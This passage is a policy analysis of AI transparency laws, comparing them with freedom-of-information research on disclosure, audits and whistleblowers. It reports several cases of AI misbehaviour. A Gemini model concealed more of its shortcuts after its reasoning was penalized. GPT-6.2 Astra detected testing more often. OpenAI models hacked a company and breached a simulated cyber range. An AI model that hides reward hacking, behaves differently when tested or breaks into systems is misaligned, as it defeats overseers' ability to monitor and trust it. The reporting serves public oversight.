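The table below lists eight important facts about AI developers that came out between October and early December 2026. Each concerns how developers build, test or control their models, or how the models affect users. The selection deliberately includes different routes to publication, so the number of rows for a route doesn't show how common that route is.

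The companies themselves disclosed three of the facts without a safety law requiring it. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text they haven't seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Google described a training error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). When it penalized the model for taking shortcuts, it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

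Two more news reports drew on current and former employees. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their strongest internal models can ever go on sale safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls.

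The other three came from a system card, a lawsuit and a government tester. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quoted OpenAI's finding that its new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) covered a suit by eight state attorneys general. The UK AI Security Institute published its own results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

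| What became public | Route | Would SB 53 have made it public? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested | Required safety disclosure: OpenAI's system card | Perhaps, but only in summary |
| A training error led a Google model to hide more of its shortcuts | Voluntary publication | No |
| OpenAI's record of pretraining loss | Voluntary publication | No |
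| Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September | Securities filing | No; reports on the risks of internal use go only to the state |
| Many Anthropic and OpenAI staff doubt that their strongest models are safe to release | Leak: insiders' accounts to Axios | No |
| The head of OpenAI's safety reports left and called its culture "broken" | Former employee | No |
| Eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice | Lawsuit (allegations, not findings) | No; such harms fall outside "catastrophic risk" |
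| Two OpenAI models broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run | Government tester | Partly; a developer must summarize its own results and outside evaluators' role |

Full compliance with SB 53 would not have made six of these eight facts public. Some concern subjects the law does not cover, and others concern unreleased models or opinions inside the company, which officials might learn about but the public would not. The information was mostly volunteered or leaked, but the securities filing was required by law. Although that requirement exists to protect investors, the public learned from the filing how much of its own programming a developer had already handed to a model.

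The voluntary disclosures were informative, but they also served the companies' interests. Google presented its mistake as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Eight days after OpenAI published its pretraining record, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry limits on AI capability that might use the same measure. The information may still be accurate, but a company that chooses what to publish can stop when the numbers no longer support its position.

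Intermediaries added something to several of these facts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR used OpenAI's published numbers to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. METR could do this because OpenAI had released figures for many models over several years; a statement that progress had "accelerated significantly" would not have been enough.

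### What makes a document usable

If every transparency report put the results of biological-weapons tests in the same section, with the same fields for the test's name, score and threshold, a reporter on deadline could find them in a minute. The reporter would also notice an empty field more easily than an omission in a long essay. Illinois's rule that developers must provide risk summaries in a machine-readable format is a start, but those summaries are of limited use if each company includes different information.

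Companies' disclosures are comparable only if the companies count in the same way. In September 2026, many news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion. If specialist reporters can be $20 billion out on a measure as familiar as revenue, they have little chance of noticing that two companies define a "successful" cyberattack differently.

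Pretraining loss has the same weakness. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so its rivals can't run the same test. Anthropic soon released its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where Jared Kaplan warned that companies could easily game the measure. A regulator could give every developer the same test material, kept secret until the day of the test, and publish the scores side by side.

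Readers also need old versions of a developer's framework, because without them they can't tell whether the developer's justification for changing it mentions every change. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep earlier versions online. The Midas Project, a campaign group, has tracked edits to AI companies' policies, and the Internet Archive saves copies of many web pages. Both depend on donations, and the Internet Archive may remove a site at its owner's request. A state could solve this cheaply by hosting a dated copy of every framework and report, as the SEC does with company filings.

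The hardest feature to add is a right to ask follow-up questions. An FOI requester can file again when an answer raises a new question, but a reader of an SB 53 report can't make the developer reply. A legislature could let readers send questions to the regulator, which would combine similar ones and require the developer to publish its answers within 30 days. The legislature could limit questions to topics the law already covers and let the developer withhold details on the same grounds as in its reports. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent because it lets researchers vetted by a regulator apply for data held by large online platforms to study the risks those platforms create.

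The regulator would need to sort the questions because AI has made them so easy to write. British local FOI officers estimated that requesters had used AI for 5% of requests in 2025 and 11% in 2026, and told Worthy that these requests were often longer and more complex. A handful of developers required to answer every question could receive thousands. Even a short list of questions would help, because if a developer were asked about a test missing from its latest report, it would have to publish the result, explain why it was withholding it, or admit that it had stopped running the test.

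## Who checks the disclosures and what happens when they are false

An outsider who notices that a developer's safety report is false can't make any official investigate. California's Attorney General can sue, but the maximum penalty per violation is about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. FOI requesters have stronger remedies, although their requests stall when agencies lose staff. Outside auditors and a developer's own employees are best placed to catch its false statements, but California doesn't yet require audits, and its whistleblower law doesn't cover the contractors who often test models for safety.

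### Courts, commissioners and ombudsmen

In the United States, a FOIA requester whose appeal fails has to sue. The British information commissioner, and since 2019 the Canadian one, can order a public body to release a record. Germany's federal commissioner is closer to an ombudsman and can investigate a complaint and advise the agency but can't overrule it. The United States also has an ombudsman, the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), which mediates disputes and publishes advice that agencies can ignore.

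Courts have the most power, but requesters seldom win there. *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards* (Verkuil, 2002) found that federal judges reversed the agency in about 10% of the FOIA cases they decided in the 1990s. Requesters get records through lawsuits more often than this figure suggests, because agencies sometimes release them after the requester sues and before the judge rules. However, most people can't afford to sue.

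A commissioner is much cheaper to use because the requester needs no lawyer. But some Canadian institutions have ignored the commissioner's orders, and the commissioner has had to ask a court to enforce them. A government can also get rid of the commissioner. Mexico's federal information institute could issue binding orders until 2025, when the government abolished it and gave its work to a ministry.

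There is little direct evidence on which system obtains the most disclosure, because each country usually has only one and countries differ in many other ways. In experiments, citing the law often failed in southern Italy, where no commissioner could order a release, but worked in Delhi, where a commission could penalize officials. This is weak evidence for a commissioner who can act quickly, because the requests in the two studies were so different.

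The AI laws give an ordinary reader none of these remedies, although the EU's law comes slightly closer. Under it, a company that builds products on another company's model can file a formal complaint with the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks.

### What happened when FOIA staff left

A right to information also depends on having staff to process requests. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) compares staffing and backlogs at 25 large federal agencies. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, their full-time FOIA staff fell by 16%, from 5,085 to 4,272, and their backlog rose by 27%, from 255,890 requests to 324,543.

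The figures for individual agencies support a link between staffing and backlogs. Among the 25 agencies, the backlog grew at 19 of the 20 that lost staff and shrank at three of the four that added staff. At the Small Business Administration, staff grew by half and the backlog fell from 413 requests to 113.

But larger staff cuts did not consistently lead to larger increases in backlog. The Treasury lost 39% of its FOIA staff and its backlog hardly changed, while the Defense Department lost 1% and its backlog grew by 42%. Agencies may also have received more requests, or harder ones, so the totals don't show how much of the 27% the cuts caused.

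FOIA statistics show backlogs. But SB 53 sets no deadline for reviewing developers' incident reports, so if California lacks the staff to study them properly, no published figure will show it. The state could fix this by publishing how many reports it received, how many a specialist had read, and how many led to further questions.

### One request to 248 state agencies

Selin and Butcher, in *How Free Is Information?*, tested how much a law's administration matters compared with its wording. In January 2019 they mailed the same request to 248 agriculture, budget, commerce, education and health agencies across all 50 states. They asked for the names, titles and work email addresses of staff in jobs such as budgeting and regulation. About 45% of the agencies sent everything, another 9% sent part of it, and 20% refused. The most common reason for refusing was that the agency had no such records,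 although the researchers later found one of these agencies' lists on a public website.

Strict laws didn't seem to help. Selin and Butcher compared their results with an index that scores each state's law on fees, penalties, deadlines and the right to an administrative appeal. They found little connection between a state's score and whether its agencies replied, refused or sent the records.

Agencies in the same state often behaved very differently. Georgia's agencies were among the slowest on average, but its budget office answered in full within eight days. Virginia's health department refused a request because the researcher wasn't a citizen of the state, but four days later a more junior official sent the records.

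Agencies with elected leaders were more likely to respond to requests and to supply the records than those led by political appointees. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned leaders to agencies at random, but it fits the idea that officials respond to whoever can remove them. In California and New York, the attorneys general who can sue AI developers are elected, while appointees run the offices that receive incident reports.

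The study suggests that drafters shouldn't expect a stronger penalty clause to work without people who are willing and able to apply it. It doesn't show that penalties are useless, because the index records which penalties are in the statute, and many of them may never have been used. The request was also harmless, so few officials had a reason to resist it.

### Telling counties that others had complied

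Officials also respond to what similar bodies do. In an experiment reported in *Transparency by Conformity*, Wallach, ben-Aaron and colleagues (2017) found that telling county governments that other counties had already fulfilled the same kind of request affected how soon they first responded and how often they fulfilled the request completely. The researchers advise requesters to approach agencies one after another and mention the earlier releases in each new letter.

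They had expected an effect because a county may not want to look worse than its neighbors, and because an official who is unsure whether the law requires a release may follow the other counties' decisions.

The second reason could also apply to AI developers. SB 53 requires only a "summary" of risk assessments, and a cautious lawyer can read that word narrowly. Once several companies publish exact test scores without harm, another company will find it harder to argue that its scores are trade secrets. A regulator could publish a table showing which developers give a score, a threshold and a test name for each required topic.

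Competitive pressure is less certain to help. A county clerk may not know what other counties have released, so the letter can provide new information. AI developers already read one another's reports, and they can copy the least detailed one that a regulator has accepted. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

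There are too few developers for an experiment like the one on counties, but a regulator could randomize by topic. It could tell each developer how its rivals had handled five of the ten framework topics, chosen at random, and see whether the developer's coverage of those five became more detailed the next year than its coverage of the other five.

### Who enforces the AI laws

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, though it is best known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. The office gained an AI science adviser, Michael Chen, in June 2026 (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*). Chen had worked at METR, where he advised leading developers on their safety frameworks and helped with outside evaluations. His background suits the role well, but reviewing several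 companies' reports is a lot of work for one adviser.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, points out that the office also has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken the law, and a developer that honestly reports a serious danger and follows its own weak framework may not have broken any.

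New York is starting later but with a larger structure. Its Department of Financial Services has a new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), which will receive incident reports, publish annual reports on model safety and recommend changes to the law. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect. He is Marc Gilman, the deputy director, a technology lawyer and former compliance chief (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

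Large developers must register with DIGIT by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration is useful because it is hard to tell from public information which companies such laws cover. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have passed California's computing threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue test. A register gives officials a list to check, and they are likely to question a company that stays off it.

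New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has set up a separate unit to lead enforcement. It will also handle privacy, online scams, chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, and intimate images made with AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit may find it hard to give frontier developers much time, because these other cases have identifiable victims who will complain, while a vague paragraph about biological weapons in a developer's disclosure does not.

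| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties | Attorney General, through the courts | Attorney General, through the courts | European Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |
| Publicly known specialists | An AI science adviser since June 2026 | DIGIT's deputy director and the head of the Attorney General's unit | More than 125 AI Office staff in 2025, many of them on other work |
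| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has much stronger powers than either state. It can demand documents, test models itself, and restrict models or recall them from the market. It can also fine companies that give it incorrect or misleading information. These powers date only from August 2026, so whether they deter companies is still unproven.

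The states could make up for some of their weakness by sharing what they learn. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Each state would then not need to find its own expert on every risk.

A year after SB 53 passed, California relies more on what developers report than on checking it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) list basic choices the state still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, but think California must also build its capacity for independent evaluation and make sure that officials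 receive enough information about serious incidents.

The report's list of contributors shows how few specialists are available. One writer, Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### A penalty worth ten minutes of sales

OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the company takes in roughly $95,000 a minute:

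$50 billion ÷ 525,600 ≈ $95,000

$1 million ÷ $95,000 ≈ 10.5 minutes

New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about half an hour of revenue. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. However, the Commission would use the previous financial year's turnover, which is lower for a fast-growing company.

The California figure could rise if a court counted each report containing a false statement as a separate violation. If a developer repeated one false statement in reports on 30 models, the maximum would then be $30 million, or a little over five hours of revenue. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. It does require the penalty to depend on how serious the violation was, so most penalties should fall below the maximum.

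The Attorney General must also prove the case. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General could easily disprove "The model scored 31% on the virus test" if the company's records show 71%, but would find it almost impossible to disprove "We believe our safeguards are appropriate."

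### Costs larger than the penalty

A developer could pay far more for a false safety report than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation if the report misled investors. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle an SEC charge that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew a firm had already done so. In the same week, the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking an earlier privacy order.

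Shareholders can also sue. If a company worth $500 billion lost 1% of its value when the truth about a model came out, its shareholders would lose $5 billion. To recover any of that, they would have to show that the company misled them about something important and that this caused the loss.

Someone injured by a model could use a false report as evidence that the developer knew about a danger. Banks, hospitals and governments might cancel contracts with a supplier that had lied about its testing. For a company that depends on large customers, the threat of losing those contracts is probably more serious than any penalty in the state laws.

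These consequences have the same weakness as the penalty, because they apply mainly to specific statements. American courts often dismiss investors' claims about general boasts, such as a promise to take safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on such statements. None of these consequences follows until somebody discovers that the statement was false.

### What an outside audit can find

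An auditor with access to a developer's records can check claims that readers of its disclosures can't. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that independent testers will spend two weeks trying to get weapon-making instructions out of each new model, and then reports that they did. The auditor can check the dates, the testers' contracts and the logs of what they tried. Nobody regularly checks whether the records that agencies release under FOI laws are true.

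Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required one from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits in other ways, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for officially designating organizations that can verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone who isn't on it from carrying out the audits it covers.

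These laws regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one, though that could change. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement both faster and gave a group of experts two months to recommend further steps, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The ideas under consideration include placing a verification organization permanently inside each frontier company and having one verify the frameworks and reports that SB 53 requires. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require audits by state-licensed auditors.

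A compliance audit checks whether a company kept its promises, not whether those promises were adequate. A developer would therefore pass more easily if it promised two days of testing instead of two weeks. To correct that, an auditor would need the authority to criticize the framework itself or to run its own tests.

The other difficulty is who pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less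 likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

A state could copy this by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors from AB 1405's register and rechecking a sample of their work. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so rechecks would catch less. But auditors would be just as tempted to please their clients, and with so few clients, losing one could ruin an auditor.

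Critics object that audits would be costly and that too few people can do them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, also opposed California's two laws because they would create rules for one state while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported both laws but also wants mandatory national requirements.

Cost is the weakest of these objections. A $5 million annual audit would take less than 1% of revenue for any company that California's law defines as large, and 0.01% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The shortage of auditors is real, as Ziosi, Singer and colleagues' call for more evaluation capacity suggests. But only a handful of developers need auditing, and a definite start date, like the one in Illinois, may persuade firms to hire and train people. States could answer the complaint about fragmentation by accepting one another's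 audits.

### Employees who report false statements

Employees may know what a company left out of the information it gave its auditors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. A misleading safety report is harder to recognize than false accounts, but employees of AI developers should have a similar advantage from being inside the company.

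LawAI considers the range of things employees can report to be SB 53's main success in whistleblower protection. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law is protected from retaliation for telling the authorities. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to make a false safety statement, fail to report an incident or violate its own framework, so the protection covers reports of all three. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a serious danger even when the company has broken no law.

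Large developers must set up an internal channel through which these employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and inform its board every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a concern, and gives the employee a reason to go to the state if the updates show no progress.

LawAI also found several gaps:

- Contractors have no protection under SB 53, although companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Outside evaluation firms have none either.
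- It is unclear who counts as an employee working on critical safety incidents. The phrase could cover anyone in information security or only a small safety team.
- To report a danger that breaks no law, the employee must judge whether it is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Few people can estimate that with confidence.
- An employee can use the internal channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reported an honest hunch and whose name leaked out might have no claim.

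*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies for protection. Every employee can report a violation, so "illusion" is too strong, but it more fairly describes the position of a contractor who discovers that a published test result is false.

The state's penalty for retaliating against an employee is at most $10,000 per violation, an amount OpenAI earns in about six seconds. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent, because the employee could win damages and a court order, and the company would have to prove that it had a legitimate reason for its action. But the employee has to be willing to spend years in court against a former employer.

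New York's general whistleblower law is broader, since it protects contractors and covers reports of serious dangers to public health even when no law has been broken. A tester whose contract falls under New York law may therefore be safer reporting a false statement than one doing the same job in San Francisco. In September 2026, James's office reminded technology workers that they can report dangerous AI development through its online portal.

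California could close that gap by extending its protections to contractors and evaluators. It could also pay whistleblowers for good information, which SB 53 doesn't do. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they can receive a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in industries without such rewards. A share of a $1 million penalty wouldn't compensate an AI engineer for a lost career, so a reward would work only if the state also raised the penalty or paid the reward from another fund.

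## What AI developers have disclosed under the new laws

The first documents that AI developers published under the new laws mostly fit the prediction from FOI research. OpenAI describes its committees and security controls in reasonable detail, but writes little about outside testing or models it uses only internally. Several large developers did not meet an EU requirement to summarize their training data. After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, a California official concluded that the state's reporting rules didn't apply. The public learned about the hack from the victim and OpenAI.

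### What developers disclosed before the laws

The best available baseline is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. They score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the computing power used in training, the risks it tested for and its rules for users. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it publishes enough detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) contains the latest scores and came out in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect.

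| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers' search of public material | Reports that companies submitted | Reports from seven companies; researchers' search for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | Revised 100 |

The average fell by 17 points in 2025, but the researchers had also rewritten the indicators to require more specific facts, particularly about how companies acquire training data and how people use their models. A company could therefore lose points without publishing any less. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI came joint last with 14 points.

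The rise in the average score in 2024 is just as hard to interpret. The indicators stayed the same, but the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. This led companies to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of it earned points, the average score without it would have been about 41, close to the scores in 2023 and 2025. Companies seem to have disclosed more in 2024 largely because the researchers asked them to, which supports giving outsiders a way to request particular facts.

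Comparing individual disclosures across both years avoids these problems. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of the three.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. Companies tend to publish test results but often leave out details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data.

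### Training data summaries

California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court, requires developers to disclose a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. But the law sets no format. A developer could list its sources as "public web pages, licensed archives and synthetic text", and a novelist still couldn't tell from the summary whether the developer had used a particular book.

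*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it. There is therefore no official list of which developers have complied, or how well. The Attorney General would probably have to sue under California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

A full summary could cost a developer much more than that by helping copyright owners sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the equivalent of 600,000 maximum penalties, to settle a case brought by authors. A developer that considers only these costs will keep its summary vague.

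The EU is more specific and gives developers a template for summarizing their training data. The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five published summaries in March 2026. Four passed, including one by Swiss AI, a public research project, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The researchers found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

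The five-point scale from the council experiments also works for these summaries. It runs from 0 for silence to 4 for doing more than the law requires. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI scored 0, or 1 if an isolated paragraph counts. Microsoft scored 2 because its summary was not detailed enough, and Swiss AI scored at least 3.

Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the large developers were taking advantage of a delay in enforcement, because the European Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026. That explanation is more plausible than the burden of writing a summary, since small open-source teams managed to write them. But those teams had less to lose by disclosing, because they already publish much of how they build their models. The EU also gives developers until August 2027 to write summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began. That extension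 doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty took effect.

### Two safety policies instead of one

Many large developers already had a public safety policy when SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In response to the new laws, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document for legal purposes and kept the first as a voluntary policy.

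On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It describes the tiers Anthropic uses to rate a model's capabilities, its safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

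SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously", and Anthropic scores 3 on that item. Anthropic published its framework 13 days before the law took effect and told readers where to find it. But its web viewer made the text hard to copy or download, which makes comparing versions inconvenient.

According to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. The document serves as both OpenAI's California framework and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI describes its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

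A company can reasonably keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53, because it can then try out stricter commitments without risking a penalty whenever it falls short. But the law penalizes a company for breaking its commitments only if they are in the framework, so the company can choose which of its promises the state can enforce. If it openly stopped following its voluntary policy, the state could probably do nothing, though lying about following it might still violate the law's ban on misleading statements.

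OpenAI's legal document is weaker than its voluntary one on safeguards. The Preparedness Framework calls for specific protections once a model's cybersecurity risk is "high", while the new document promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model. The law firm ZwillGen had expected the opposite, and warned developers that SB 53 might require them to make their existing policies more specific.

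The new document covers one more risk, harmful manipulation, which includes election interference. Marchetti notes that critics accused OpenAI of quietly dropping manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI probably brought it back because the EU's code covers it. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation.

### OpenAI's framework, topic by topic

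The table shows how OpenAI's framework scored on the ten topics that SB 53 requires. A 1 means the framework mentions the topic without giving real information, a 2 means it gives only background, and a 3 means it gives what the statute requires.

| Topic | What OpenAI wrote | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Names several standards, but not what OpenAI does differently because of them | 2 |
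| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, without test names or scores | 3 |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safety mitigations", without saying which safeguards each tier requires | 2 |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | A written justification for accepting the risk, informed by an internal Safety Advisory Group | 3 |
| Outside evaluators | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | 1 |
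| Updates to the framework | A yearly review, and a published record of material changes within 30 days | 3 |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, approval by more than one person, access logs and outside security certifications | 3 |
| Critical safety incidents | A general outline, with the criteria left to a separate response plan | 2 |
| Internal governance | Names the responsible companies and board committees | 3 |
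| Risk from internal use | Covers models used internally "in some cases", without saying which | 1 |

The sentence about outside experts commits OpenAI to nothing, because it would be true even if the company never consulted one. But OpenAI lists things that experts might do, such as stress-testing its safeguards, so a lenient grader could give the sentence a 2. The wording understates what happens in practice, since the UK AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's models. Perhaps OpenAI wrote "may" because a firmer promise would create legal risk.

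OpenAI did better on thresholds than the FOI research predicted. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A biologist can dispute this threshold but can't tell whether a model has crossed it, because the framework omits the test scores that OpenAI sets in advance and leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment". SB 53 accounts for little of the detail in these thresholds, since OpenAI took much of the wording from its voluntary policy.

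Developers can be more precise when they choose to be. In a voluntary policy of August 2025, xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in the company's tests. Outsiders could hold xAI to that number, although the number's value depends on how hard the tests are.

The other grades fit the prediction better. OpenAI scored 3 on governance, updates and security, where a full answer is unlikely to embarrass it. It scored 1 or 2 on safeguards, outside evaluators, incidents and internal use, where outsiders could use a precise answer to criticize it.

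### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

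OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It had explained in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It also said that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safety report was meant to clarify it.

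Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international tests of how well AI completes tasks by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

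The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint remains an allegation.

OpenAI's interpretation may have been sincere, but the company clarified the rule and announced how it had applied it in the same report. A safety rule does little to constrain a release if the developer can wait until release day to decide what the rule means. Whether OpenAI clarified the rule or changed it also matters legally, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for any material change to its framework.

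The dispute also shows how disclosure can work. The Midas Project could complain because OpenAI had published a specific rule and the risk rating that triggered it. SB 53 requires a large developer to report the steps it took under its framework. OpenAI scores 3 on that item because it explained why it had left out the safeguards, which allowed readers to dispute its reasons.

The legal document that OpenAI published in May doesn't tie particular safeguards to a cybersecurity rating, so the same complaint would be harder to make under it. The complaint may not be why OpenAI chose vaguer wording, since Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary documents before anyone accused it of violating SB 53.

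### The hack that California's law didn't cover

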